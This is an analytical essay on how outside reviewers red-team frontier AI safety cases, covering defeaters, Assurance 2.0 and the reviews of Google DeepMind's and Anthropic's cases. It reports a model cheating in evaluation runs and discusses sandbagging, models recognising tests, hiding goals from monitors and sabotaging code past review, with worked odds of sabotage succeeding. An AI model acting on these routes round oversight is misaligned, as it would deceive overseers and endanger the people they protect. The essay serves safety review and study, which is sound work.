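The safeguards described in a case accepted on the day of release may be different a month later. Clymer and colleagues include a claim that the developer will maintain or improve its safeguards. Their evidence is the developer's own procedures and the observation that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. This overlooks people inside the company, who can loosen the safeguards at any time and have reason to, because safeguards annoy customers and cost money.

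OpenAI has said that it expects to change Astra's safeguards after release. It launched the model with more friction than it ultimately intends, warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and plans to recalibrate them and widen access. On 29 September, less than four weeks after release, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the system card. Each change may be sensible, but a test of how people misuse a chat assistant is weak evidence about an always-on agent.

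Small adjustments can make a claim false. If the company in the running example relaxes a classifier because biology students complain, and its safeguards then deter 85 attackers instead of 90, the average attacker's chance rises from 1.9 to 2.35 times the baseline. The company should therefore record in the case which settings it tested and which changes require a new evaluation. These changes should include loosening a classifier, admitting a new group of users and giving the model a new tool.

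The standard can also change. OpenAI wants the new version of its framework to cover safeguards during training as well as after release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The existing argument for Astra would then need checking against requirements that did not exist when OpenAI's leadership accepted that argument.

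## How a third party red-teams a safety case

In the running example, the company's own staff wrote the safeguard case. They think the model is ready and would probably like to see it released. Even if they are honest, they may show confirmation bias, the common tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one already holds. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce.

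Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among the problems it takes from her papers. She has also suggested that the bias spreads to regulators, who adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should be opposing them. She proposes that reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe.

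### The Nimrod inquiry and the evidence on safety cases

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had written a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of a government-commissioned inquiry, found that the case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". According to Parallel Project Training's summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the case had been the best opportunity to catch serious design flaws that had lain dormant for years. Haddon-Cave thought its writers had treated it as paperwork, and he wanted people to remember that safety cases are for managing risk, not for assuming safety. He also held QinetiQ partly responsible, so having an outside adviser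 does not guarantee a good safety case.

Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" rather than abolishing them. In a statement that December, he welcomed the ministry's plan for a new approach to safety cases. The government rejected the name change, one of only four of his 84 recommendations it turned down, according to slides by the UK MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator set up after his report.

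Other engineers have defended the method more directly. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write the case only at the end of development. For AI this premise is often true, as Feakins and colleagues complain. Habli and colleagues do take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, asked why the people who check aircraft designs in civil aviation don't suffer badly from the same bias. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias in how assessors treated it.

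These are the impressions of experienced people, and neither side has much better evidence. Habli and colleagues point out that for most safety activities nobody has established whether they work or are worth their cost. There is even less evidence for AI. Feakins and colleagues list the main research on safety cases for AI alignment, none of which had been formally peer reviewed.

The evidence for outside review in particular is mostly anecdotal. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the lead author of the Google DeepMind review, describes how external reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it could launch by accident. Someone involved in that review thought they found the problem partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. One case does not show how often outsiders find what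 insiders miss, but the harm from an accidental missile launch would far outweigh the expense of a review.

### Attacking the argument and attacking the model

Whether a model's misbehavior in testing matters to the safety case depends on what the case claims. The company in the example claims that its safeguards add 60 days to the 30 an attacker would otherwise need, and that 90 out of 100 attackers give up before the 90 days are over. Suppose an outside tester finds a jailbreak that cuts the added time to 10 days, and that 40 of the 100 attackers would persist for the 40 days they now need. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.19 to 0.46 a year. The average attacker's chance of success is now 4.6 times what it would be without the model, so the top-level claim, which allows no more than a doubling, is false.

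If another tester gets the model to write an abusive poem, the result may embarrass the company but doesn't affect its safety case, which contains no claim about poems. The case can also fail without anyone testing the model. A reader could notice that attackers who persist are likely to be more skilled than those who give up, which was enough to make the claim false in the earlier calculation.

Safety engineers call a specific reason for doubt a defeater, and Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as the jailbreak. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the quality of the evidence, for instance because some of the paid testers own shares in the company. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. If the testers worked only in English, their times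 may be accurate but provide little evidence of how long an attacker who writes in Russian would take.

### Claims, Arguments, Evidence and Assurance 2.0

Reviewers need to see how a safety case is structured before they can find its weak points. They can use the Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) method to draw it as a tree of claims and evidence. Each argument in the tree is a single step that connects evidence to a claim, or several smaller claims to a larger one.

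CAE has five standard kinds of step. A writer can split a claim into parts, swap it for a similar claim that is easier to check, make a vague claim precise, calculate one quantity from others, or support a claim directly with evidence. Most steps need a side claim stating what must be true for the step to work. The company in the example splits its top-level claim into three parts: its safeguards deter at least 89 of 100 attackers, nobody steals the weights, and staff keep the safeguards running. The side claim is that nothing else could make the top-level claim false. Writers often leave out side claims because they seem obvious, so they are a good place for a reviewer to start.

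In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a stricter method, of the same name, for building and challenging such trees. They want every step above the evidence to be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims and the side claim are true, the larger claim must be true. They write that with deductive steps, "doubts have nowhere to hide". A writer who cannot yet make a step deductive adds a side claim that something is missing and leaves it without evidence, so the gap stays visible.

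Evidence can never prove a claim deductively, since no set of tests proves what a model will do next year. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore have people weigh each piece of evidence and, once it passes some threshold, treat the claim it supports as true for the rest of the argument. Their method doesn't specify the threshold. The whole case meets their standard when its authors have searched thoroughly for defeaters and dealt with them, and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion.

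### Team, first reading and scope

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* contains the most detailed published procedure for reviewing a frontier AI safety case. The reviewers first choose a leader with experience of safety cases, who recruits people able to judge the case's claims. For the company in the example, the team would need a safety engineer, somebody who has run AI evaluations, and a microbiologist who knows where novices get stuck. The paper also recommends that newcomers practise on a small case that another team has already reviewed and then compare results.

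Each member then reads the case alone and writes down every doubt before the team discusses it. If the leader announced at the first meeting that the main problem was the jailbreak tests, the others would probably spend their time on those tests. The leader collects the lists and assigns work according to each person's expertise. The team should keep the original lists and review them at the end, because it will have forgotten some early doubts without resolving them.

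The reviewers next establish what decision the case supports. A case that a company uses to justify a public release deserves a stricter review than one it publishes as research. The reviewers also need to know which risks the case covers, how long it is valid, and what its main terms mean. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) puts "What is the system?" first among its questions about AI assurance.

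To answer it, the reviewers draw a diagram of the system's parts and the people around them. For a chat assistant, the diagram would include the language model, the instructions and documents it receives, its memory, its tools, the classifiers, the logs, and the staff who can suspend an account or shut the service down. The reviewers can use the diagram to find parts that nobody tested. In the example, the company tested its classifiers on single conversations, but the assistant's memory lets a user spread a project over many conversations. If the developer has no diagram, the reviewers have to draw their own and ask whether it is right.

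### An independent account of how harm could arise

Before studying the developer's hazard analysis, the reviewers make their own list of ways the system could contribute to a disaster. They include direct routes, such as an attacker getting past the classifiers, and slower ones in which the defences are weakened first. For example, the support team might loosen a classifier after students complain, and an attacker might find the gap six months later. The reviewers then compare their list with the developer's and investigate the differences.

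It matters that the red team lists possible dangers before seeing those in the safety case, because people who see a list of dangers tend to think of variations on it. This is hard in practice because by this stage everyone has read the safety case, which usually describes the dangers its authors considered. A team could get round this by having one member read only the description of the system until the list is finished.

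The reviewers also use this account to decide how demanding to be. They consider how severe the harm could be, how many people or systems are exposed to it, and whether anyone could intervene in time. A free service with millions of users and a possible death toll in the thousands needs much stronger evidence than a tool that twenty employees use under supervision.

### Checking inferences and listing defeaters

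The reviewers now go through the tree step by step and ask whether each larger claim could be false even if everything beneath it were true. *Lessons from External Review* describes two reviewers who each took one branch of the argument and then criticised the other's work. In the example, the reviewers would reach the step where the company calculates a chance of 1.9 times the baseline from 90 deterred attackers. That calculation holds only if people who persist are no more skilled than people who give up, and the company never wrote a side claim saying so.

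Barrett and colleagues supply a checklist for this stage. One item is equivocation, where a word changes meaning between levels of the tree. The company's top-level argument might count an attacker as "deterred" only if he abandons the model for good, while its test report counts a tester as deterred once he has stopped for the day. Another item is circularity. An evaluation cannot show that a model lacks an ability if the evaluation's designers assumed this from the start. Barrett and colleagues also suggest that the team imagine the safety case has already failed and identify the most likely reason.

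The reviewers enter each doubt in a list and note which part of the tree it affects.

| Defeater | Type | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak cuts the added time from 60 days to 10 | Rebutting | Claim that at least 89 of 100 attackers are deterred |
| Some paid testers own shares in the company | Undermining | Measurements of the added time |
| Testers worked only in English | Undercutting | Step from testers' times to attackers' times |
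| Attackers who persist may be more skilled | Undercutting | Calculation of the average attacker's chance |

Under Assurance 2.0, an open defeater leaves the claim it affects and every claim above it unsupported, so the list above would be enough to stop the case. A long list can take months to work through, so Barrett and colleagues advise starting with defeaters that are likely to hold, would do the most damage and are easy to check. Asking the testers about their shareholdings takes an afternoon, for example, while finding out how skilled persistent attackers are may be impossible.

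The reviewers also read the sources that the case cites. Suppose the company's claim that only a tenth of attackers would persist for 90 days rests on a study of people who dropped out of online chemistry courses. Even if the study is sound, its findings may not apply to somebody planning a mass killing, whose motives differ from a student's. A source may also support only a weaker claim than the case makes, as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument found.

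### Weighing a clean test result

When reviewers weigh a test, they ask whether its tasks fairly represent the ability in question, whether the model really did badly on them, and whether it would also do badly in deployment. Bloomfield and Rushby add that evidence supports a claim only if that evidence would be less likely were the claim false. Authors looking for support tend to skip this comparison.

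In a hypothetical example, a company claims that its model lacks the ability to converse in a private code that the classifiers can't read. Before seeing any test results, a reviewer gives the claim a 70 percent chance of being true. Testers then prompt the model to use such codes, and the classifiers catch every attempt. If the model lacks the ability, the chance of this clean result is 95 percent. The reviewer must also estimate how often a model that has the ability would produce the same result, perhaps because the testers' prompts were poor or because the model held back.

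If an able model would test clean 20 percent of the time, the probability that the model lacks the ability is now

0.70 × 0.95 / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.665 / 0.725,

or about 92 percent. If an able model would test clean half the time, the answer is 0.665 / 0.815, or about 82 percent. The reviewer's remaining doubt has more than doubled, from 8 percent to 18, although the test result is the same.

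| Chance that an able model tests clean | Starting from 70% | Starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92% | 76% |
| 50% | 82% | 56% |
| 95% | 70% | 40% |

In the last row, a clean result is equally likely whether or not the model has the ability, so the reviewer learns nothing from the test. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to measure how informative a clean result is without using the starting probability. The measure is the difference between the two chances of a clean result divided by their sum, which is 0.65 for the first row, 0.31 for the second and zero for the last.

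A second clean test can add little evidence. If it were independent of the first, with the same 95 percent chance of a clean result for a model without the capability and 20 percent for a model with it, it would raise the reviewer's confidence that the model lacks the capability from 92 percent to 98. But if a capable model that slipped through the first test had a 90 percent chance of slipping through the second, because the same people wrote both sets of prompts, the reviewer's confidence would stay at about 92 percent.

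The reviewers may still decline to publish a number. The table shows that the result depends heavily on the starting probability and on how often a model that has the capability would fail to show it in testing, which nobody has measured. Two careful reviewers could report 92 and 56 percent from the same test. The main dispute is usually about whether the test resembles deployment, and a percentage hides that dispute in one of its inputs. The company may also quote the 92 percent without the assumptions behind it.

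Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend numerical estimates in most cases and think that "low", "medium" and "high" bring most of the benefit. The Google DeepMind reviewers used five verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The two who did the weighing found that the exercise made them examine the evidence from several angles, but that its outputs were not directly useful. I.J. Good and Alan Turing developed the underlying method for wartime codebreaking, where they could check their answers, which reviewers of a safety case can rarely do.

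Even good tests may be the wrong kind of evidence for the most serious risks. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that when very high confidence is needed, testing is insufficient without a thorough understanding of how the system works inside. Nobody has that understanding of a frontier model, so a reviewer who accepts this standard will reject almost any case that relies on the model's own behavior.

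### Counter-cases, the report and the reply

A list of forty defeaters is hard to act on, because a reader can't easily tell which ones would defeat the safety case, alone or together. The reviewers therefore arrange the strongest into counter-cases, which are structured arguments, with their own claims and evidence, that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. In the example, a counter-case might be that the company has not shown that its safeguards deter 89 of 100 attackers, because its testers worked only in English, its figure for persistence comes from chemistry students, and nobody tested conversations spread over several weeks.

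Bloomfield and Rushby originally described a more ambitious version, an argument that the top-level claim is false. In the example, reviewers would have to show that the model more than doubles an attacker's chance of success, and they may have no way to do so. They can much more easily show that the company has not proved its claim, which is often enough for someone deciding on a release. Either kind of counter-case has an advantage over the case it attacks, because a single strong defeater can be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving the work to a separate team, but warn that a team working entirely alone may attack an argument the developer never made.

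The reviewers then draft a report and send it to the developer. The developer can refute a defeater, change the system or the argument to remove it, or concede that it remains. For instance, it might reply that it has now tested in twelve languages and found no difference. The reviewers check the new evidence and update the list. Reviewers in close contact with the developer can also send a case back within days if it lacks something basic, such as a description of the system, rather than spend weeks reconstructing what is missing.

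Barrett and colleagues compare this exchange to a trial, in which the biases of prosecution and defence largely cancel out.

The comparison with a trial is only partly convincing. A trial has a judge, and although the company and its reviewers have opposite biases, arguing with each other will not reveal a danger that neither has thought of.

A successful attack on the argument also doesn't prove that the system is dangerous. As a contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* observed, some systems with badly flawed arguments turn out to be acceptably safe. The report should therefore distinguish claims that are false from claims that nobody has shown to be true. In the example, the jailbreak is a finding of the first kind, and the problem with the chemistry students is one of the second.

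### Residual risk and confidence in the top-level claim

Some doubts will remain after every round of replies. Under Assurance 2.0, somebody must assess the risk each one poses and explicitly accept it. The reviewers can check that the developer has done this, and may want to estimate the risks themselves first. They should also watch for serious problems that the developer has relabelled as residual, since residual doubts are minor by definition. For example, the case is unfinished if the developer cannot say whether its safeguards deter 90 attackers or 50.

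Barrett and colleagues found a difficulty that may be common in AI. Developers often respond to unknown dangers by promising to monitor the system after release. The risk that monitoring might miss something also needs to be assessed, but nobody can estimate the likelihood or severity of an unidentified danger. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, meaning the ability to limit the damage and recover whatever the cause.

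A decision-maker will also want to know how confident to be in the top-level claim. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate this for a small piece of a cybersecurity case, which claimed that a developer would detect a new type of attack and take its system offline within seven days. The argument had seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95 percent confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3 percent confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Adding the seven doubts of 0.7 percent gives almost the same answer, a total doubt of about 5 percent. Adding still works when the components are related, though it can then be too pessimistic.

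In a less favorable example, Barrett and colleagues assumed confidence of 60, 90 and 80 percent in the evidence for the three main claims, along with some doubt about the side claims. Multiplying the confidence levels gave 20 percent confidence in the conclusion. Subtracting the total doubt from 100 percent gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

Such calculations also produce higher results when a company leaves out assumptions. A company that lists twenty assumptions and is 99 percent sure of each gets a result of 82 percent, while one that makes the same twenty assumptions but lists only five gets 95 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby allow people to adjust the result upwards for a more thorough argument, but the size of the adjustment is a matter of opinion.

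The inputs are also a problem. Barrett and colleagues had 50 simulated experts, all run on one small OpenAI model, revise their estimates over several rounds. The panel estimated a 67 percent probability that developers are disincentivised from shutting down their systems, and repeated runs differed by only about six points. The estimate is therefore reproducible, but copies of one model may all make the same error.

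Barrett and colleagues report that 13 of the 19 practitioners interviewed had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposed methods and showed that all of them could give implausible results. They wrote that they knew of little evidence that any such technique would be trustworthy in practice.

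A reviewer can still use rough numbers to find where a case is weakest, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and to see how much doubt about the argument matters. Suppose a case concludes that the yearly probability of a catastrophe is below 10⁻⁷. A reviewer is 95 percent confident in the argument, but thinks the probability could be one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. The 5 percent chance that it is wrong then contributes 0.05 × 10⁻³, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 500 times the limit. Almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so the decision-maker learns more from a description of its weakest steps than from the figure of 10⁻⁷.

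### Signs that a review has failed

A review can follow every step and still be worthless if it starts too late. One round of the Google DeepMind review took about four person-months. A team of six that receives the documents a week before launch has less than one and a half person-months. By then the company has already booked the advertising, so reviewers may find a serious flaw but will be under great pressure to describe it as something to fix in the next version.

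Sometimes the conclusion is decided before the review begins. The contract might ask the reviewers to "confirm" that the system is safe, or the developer might announce the release date before the review. A good test is to ask both the developer and the reviewers what finding would stop the release. If neither can name one, the developer has commissioned an endorsement. Reviewers can also decide in advance to reject the case, and if they would reject any case, the developer has no reason to improve this one.

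Unanswered defeaters are easier for an outsider to spot, provided the list is public. The company may report how many it has resolved out of the total, such as 28 of 30, a measure that *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes. But this count treats all defeaters alike, and the two left over could be the jailbreak and the skill of persistent attackers. A reader should look for the reply to each defeater, and be suspicious if the company released the system while replies were still "under consideration".

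The failure that is hardest to see from outside is testing only what the developer offers. In the example, the company might provide the chat service in English, with fresh accounts and no memory, and the reviewers might test it thoroughly and find nothing. Their report would be accurate, but it would not cover attackers who use the memory or other languages. Reviewers should ask to test the configurations that appear in their own account of how harm could arise, and list in the report any that the company refused to let them test.

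## What external reviews of published cases have found

Outsiders have published only a handful of detailed reviews of frontier developers' safety arguments. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worked almost entirely from published documents to review Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. METR had access to confidential material when it reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The reviewers did not conclude that any model was dangerous, but in every review they found weaknesses in the argument for the model's safety.

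### Six reviewers and a published paper

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* is a preprint from April 2026. Its six reviewers came from City St George's (University of London), SaferAI and a governance programme run by Arcadia Impact. Each worked about one day a week for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case.

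The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind. Mary Phuong, the first author of the safety case, clarified the top-level claim before they started, and the company could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise they relied on the paper, the company's framework and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The steps they list do not include running the tests, although Google DeepMind had released the tests.

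Barrett and colleagues praise the case for setting out its argument more openly than most public justifications for releasing a model. They list twenty defeaters, ten of which Google DeepMind had already noted. The company still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the risk each defeater posed or explain why that risk was acceptable.

### What the case left undefined

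The reviewers could not tell what the case was for. The model card cites it, which suggests it helped to justify releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Google DeepMind's later framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory, so the case may have been research that played no part in the decision.

The top-level claim was also broader than the argument for it. In the paper's diagram, the claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text is mostly about harm through scheming. The reviewers understood the broad wording to be deliberate, because Google DeepMind assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. That assumption makes an inability argument depend on a safeguard. At the end of the project, the reviewers listed confusion between inability arguments and safeguard arguments among the points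 they would have liked to pursue.

Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" either. In another paper, it wrote that deciding which harms are severe is up to society. The reviewers needed a definition to continue, so they drew on the literature to define severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

The paper also did not specify whether the system was the model alone or the model with the tools, memory and monitoring used with it. The reviewers diagrammed eleven components and found that the tests covered only one, the language model. "Internal deployment" might mean deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use.

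These gaps make the claim hard to check against events. Suppose an engineer at Google gives a coding agent too many permissions, and the agent makes a mistake that causes a $2 billion outage. The claim in the diagram then looks false, but the argument in the text is unaffected because the agent was not scheming. If "internal deployment" covers only Google DeepMind, the incident might not count.

### How far the test results reach

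Google DeepMind tested stealth with five evaluations and situational awareness with eleven. Barrett and colleagues thought that two of the stealth evaluations meaningfully supported the claim that the model lacked stealth ability. The model could have failed a third because it was bad at planning. They considered the other two weak evidence for the claim, or perhaps evidence against it. In one of those, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without detection, though this may reflect persuasiveness more than stealth.

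Nine of the eleven situational awareness evaluations tested whether the model noticed that it had to change a setting to complete its task, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. If a model with real situational awareness had a 50% chance of failing each test, it would fail all of eleven independent tests about once in 2,000 attempts, but all of three independent tests once in eight.

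For both abilities, the reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably do what the tests measured, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment. For example, most of the awareness tests ran in a single session, but a deployed model with memory could learn about its surroundings over many sessions. Its users might also tell it what it needed to know.

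### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The reviewers' strongest counter-example concerns Google DeepMind's claim, based on its comparison with employees, that a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans. The paper's diagram includes no exceptions to the premise that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm.

Barrett and colleagues respond by citing two accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in the UK alone, citing an article whose headline gives a figure of up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million. Neither accident required stealth. In both cases, staff could make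 changes with very large effects, and the ordinary controls did not stop a faulty one.

CrowdStrike's outage met the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half that amount.

Accidents can be evidence against a claim about a model that intends harm, because they test a company's controls as well as its staff. If a faulty update from an honest engineer passes review, an identical update from a malicious engineer would probably pass too, since the reviewer checks the update and cannot see the motive.

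Google DeepMind's best reply is that a saboteur cannot rely on luck. Suppose companies make ten million software changes a year and one of them causes an outage on CrowdStrike's scale. Someone who makes mistakes at random then has a one in ten million chance of causing such an outage with each change. A saboteur who wants better odds needs situational awareness to know which change would do the damage, and stealth to avoid suspicion if a reviewer stops the change. On this view, the accidents show that severe harm can happen without these abilities, but not that anyone could cause it on purpose without them.

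That reply is persuasive, but it doesn't establish how much stealth a saboteur needs. Suppose code review stops nine out of ten harmful changes. If the company investigates the first one it catches and recognises it as sabotage, the model has a 10 percent chance of success. If the company treats every caught change as an ordinary bug and lets the model continue, the chance that at least one of ten changes gets through is about 65 percent. A model therefore needs less stealth at a company that is bad at telling sabotage from error, and Google DeepMind's paper describes its oversight too vaguely for a reader to judge how well the company can tell them apart.

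In an appendix, the reviewers also mention Société Générale, the French bank that lost billions of euros in 2008 after a trader hid unauthorised bets. This case is arguably a better counter-example than either accident, since the trader meant to deceive his employer. But it suggests that deliberate harm requires some concealment.

The accidents therefore refute the premise in the diagram, but not the weaker claim that a scheming model needs some stealth and awareness. Google DeepMind could limit its top-level claim to scheming and set the required level of stealth below that of top humans, as the reviewers recommend. It would then have to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro falls short of this lower standard, which the existing tests might not do.

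### The three counter-cases

The reviewers developed three counter-cases, each arguing that Google DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. None of them argues that severe harm will occur.

One line of criticism concerns the use of test results. Google DeepMind acknowledged that its model might have been sandbagging, but it applied no countermeasure and did not work out how much sandbagging would change the conclusion. The tests also record only what a model does, so a model that understood its situation and chose not to act would get the same score as one that understood nothing. Finally, the reviewers argue that behavioural tests alone cannot establish the failure rates, on the order of 10⁻⁹, that safety engineers require of systems capable of severe harm. This last objection would defeat any developer's test-based case, so it is little reason to judge this one worse than others. Google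 DeepMind could much more easily broaden its awareness tests, which are narrow.

Another counter-case concerns human oversight. The paper doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut it down. The comparison between AI systems and employees is also weak, because AI systems work faster, produce more than people can check, and run as many copies that may all fail in the same way. People tend to trust automated systems too much, and companies save money by checking less. If AI also helps write the monitoring software, the oversight is no longer independent of the system it is meant to control.

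The remaining objection is that testing a product is not enough without assurance about the organisation that makes it. Developers keep updating their models, so a result for one version may not apply to the next. Someone must protect the test software from errors and tampering, and someone needs the authority to stop a release despite commercial pressure. Feakins and colleagues make much the same criticism of AI safety cases in general.

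Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they judged the paper by the standard for a deployment decision, not for research. A research paper does not need a log of every hazard or a named person who accepts the remaining risk. But nine near-identical tests are weak evidence by either standard, and so is a premise that a well-known accident contradicts. The reviewers add that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to Google DeepMind.

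The review also came too late to affect the release. Google DeepMind published the case in May 2025 and limited it to immediate successors within four months, so it had expired well before the review appeared.

### METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic gave METR much more material to review. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models the company had deployed as of summer 2025, as practice for obligations that its framework might later impose. They concluded that the risk of misaligned autonomous actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Their argument for Claude Opus 4 rested on three general claims: it was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. They also examined nine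 routes to harm, such as sabotage of safety research.

METR began reviewing Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report on 20 August 2025 and published its review ten weeks later. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to place Opus 4 below an autonomy threshold. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce the abilities under test. It wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but managed to interview only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's.

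Anthropic initially told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. The company's monitoring relies partly on reading this reasoning, and such pressure can teach a model to conceal its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. It later published information about the problem in another model's system card.

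A draft of METR's review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4 listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists three significant and nine minor ones, mainly because Anthropic had revised its report. METR still thought Opus 4 might be able to hide misaligned goals without any written reasoning, and that it might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed. METR also wanted to know how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research. It nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model was not very capable.

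### Claude Opus 4.6

METR was less comfortable with Anthropic's next report, on Claude Opus 4.6. It received the report on 11 February 2026, asked the company more than two dozen questions and shared a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic had argued that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's alignment assessment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists its level of agreement with this claim as "Uncertain".

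METR had two main objections. It thought the model could probably tell that many of the test scenarios were artificial, which would make good behavior in them less informative. It had also seen misconduct that the assessment missed. While measuring the model's time horizon, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it used different software and detection methods for the two models. None of this proved that the model had dangerous goals, but METR suspected there were other undiscovered problems.

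METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. The company relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought that Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had at first said that this was likely (three) or already possible (two), but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

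Even without that problem, 16 people are a small sample. If they had been chosen at random and none had thought the model could do the job, up to 17 percent of all staff could still have thought so, at 95 percent confidence. The original five are 31 percent of the sample. More importantly, a survey measures opinions, and all 16 employees could be wrong about what the model can do. METR recommended tests that could put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

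METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are good evidence that the model lacks some dramatic unexpected ability, but much weaker evidence about sabotage that does damage only later. Barrett and colleagues describe routes to harm in which one model weakens a company's defences and its successor causes the disaster months or years afterwards.

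Anthropic revised its report and sent METR the new version on 3 March. In a second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. It moved from mostly agreeing to agreeing that models trained under Anthropic's standard practices are relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals. It remained uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide such goals. Readers who see only the revised version would miss what the review changed, and METR (2026) recommends reading its review of the original.

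### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with its evidence

In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the risk that a model would automate research and development. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe as very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR wrote that it would probably disagree if it had only the evidence in the report.

Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions not detailed enough. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". It overlooked that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, which could also add to the danger. Six months later, METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's research had accelerated became central to judging whether the company had reached its research threshold.

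METR still agreed with the rating because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR's own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field. This evidence is a reasonable basis for judging the model, but Anthropic did not have it at release, so METR's agreement does not show that the company had enough evidence then.

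METR's confidence in Anthropic's evidence fell from one report to the next, but three reviews of different subjects are too few to show a trend in Anthropic's standards. More capable models are also harder to clear, because a developer can no longer point to obvious incompetence. Anthropic later moved from "very low" to "low" for newer models, which does not contradict METR's verdict on Opus 4.6.

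### What access added

| | DeepMind's scheming case | Anthropic's pilot | Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Barrett and colleagues | METR | METR | METR |
| Access | Published documents, brief contact | Unredacted report, internal review and data, written answers, one interview | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Further non-public material, plus evidence from the Opus 4.6 review |
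| Time | Four person-months over three months | Ten weeks | Two weeks to a draft, four to publication | Published in May 2026 |
| Method | Assurance 2.0, defeaters, counter-cases | Graded each claim, checked assumptions with the company | Graded each claim, questioned the company | Assessed reasoning and evidence |
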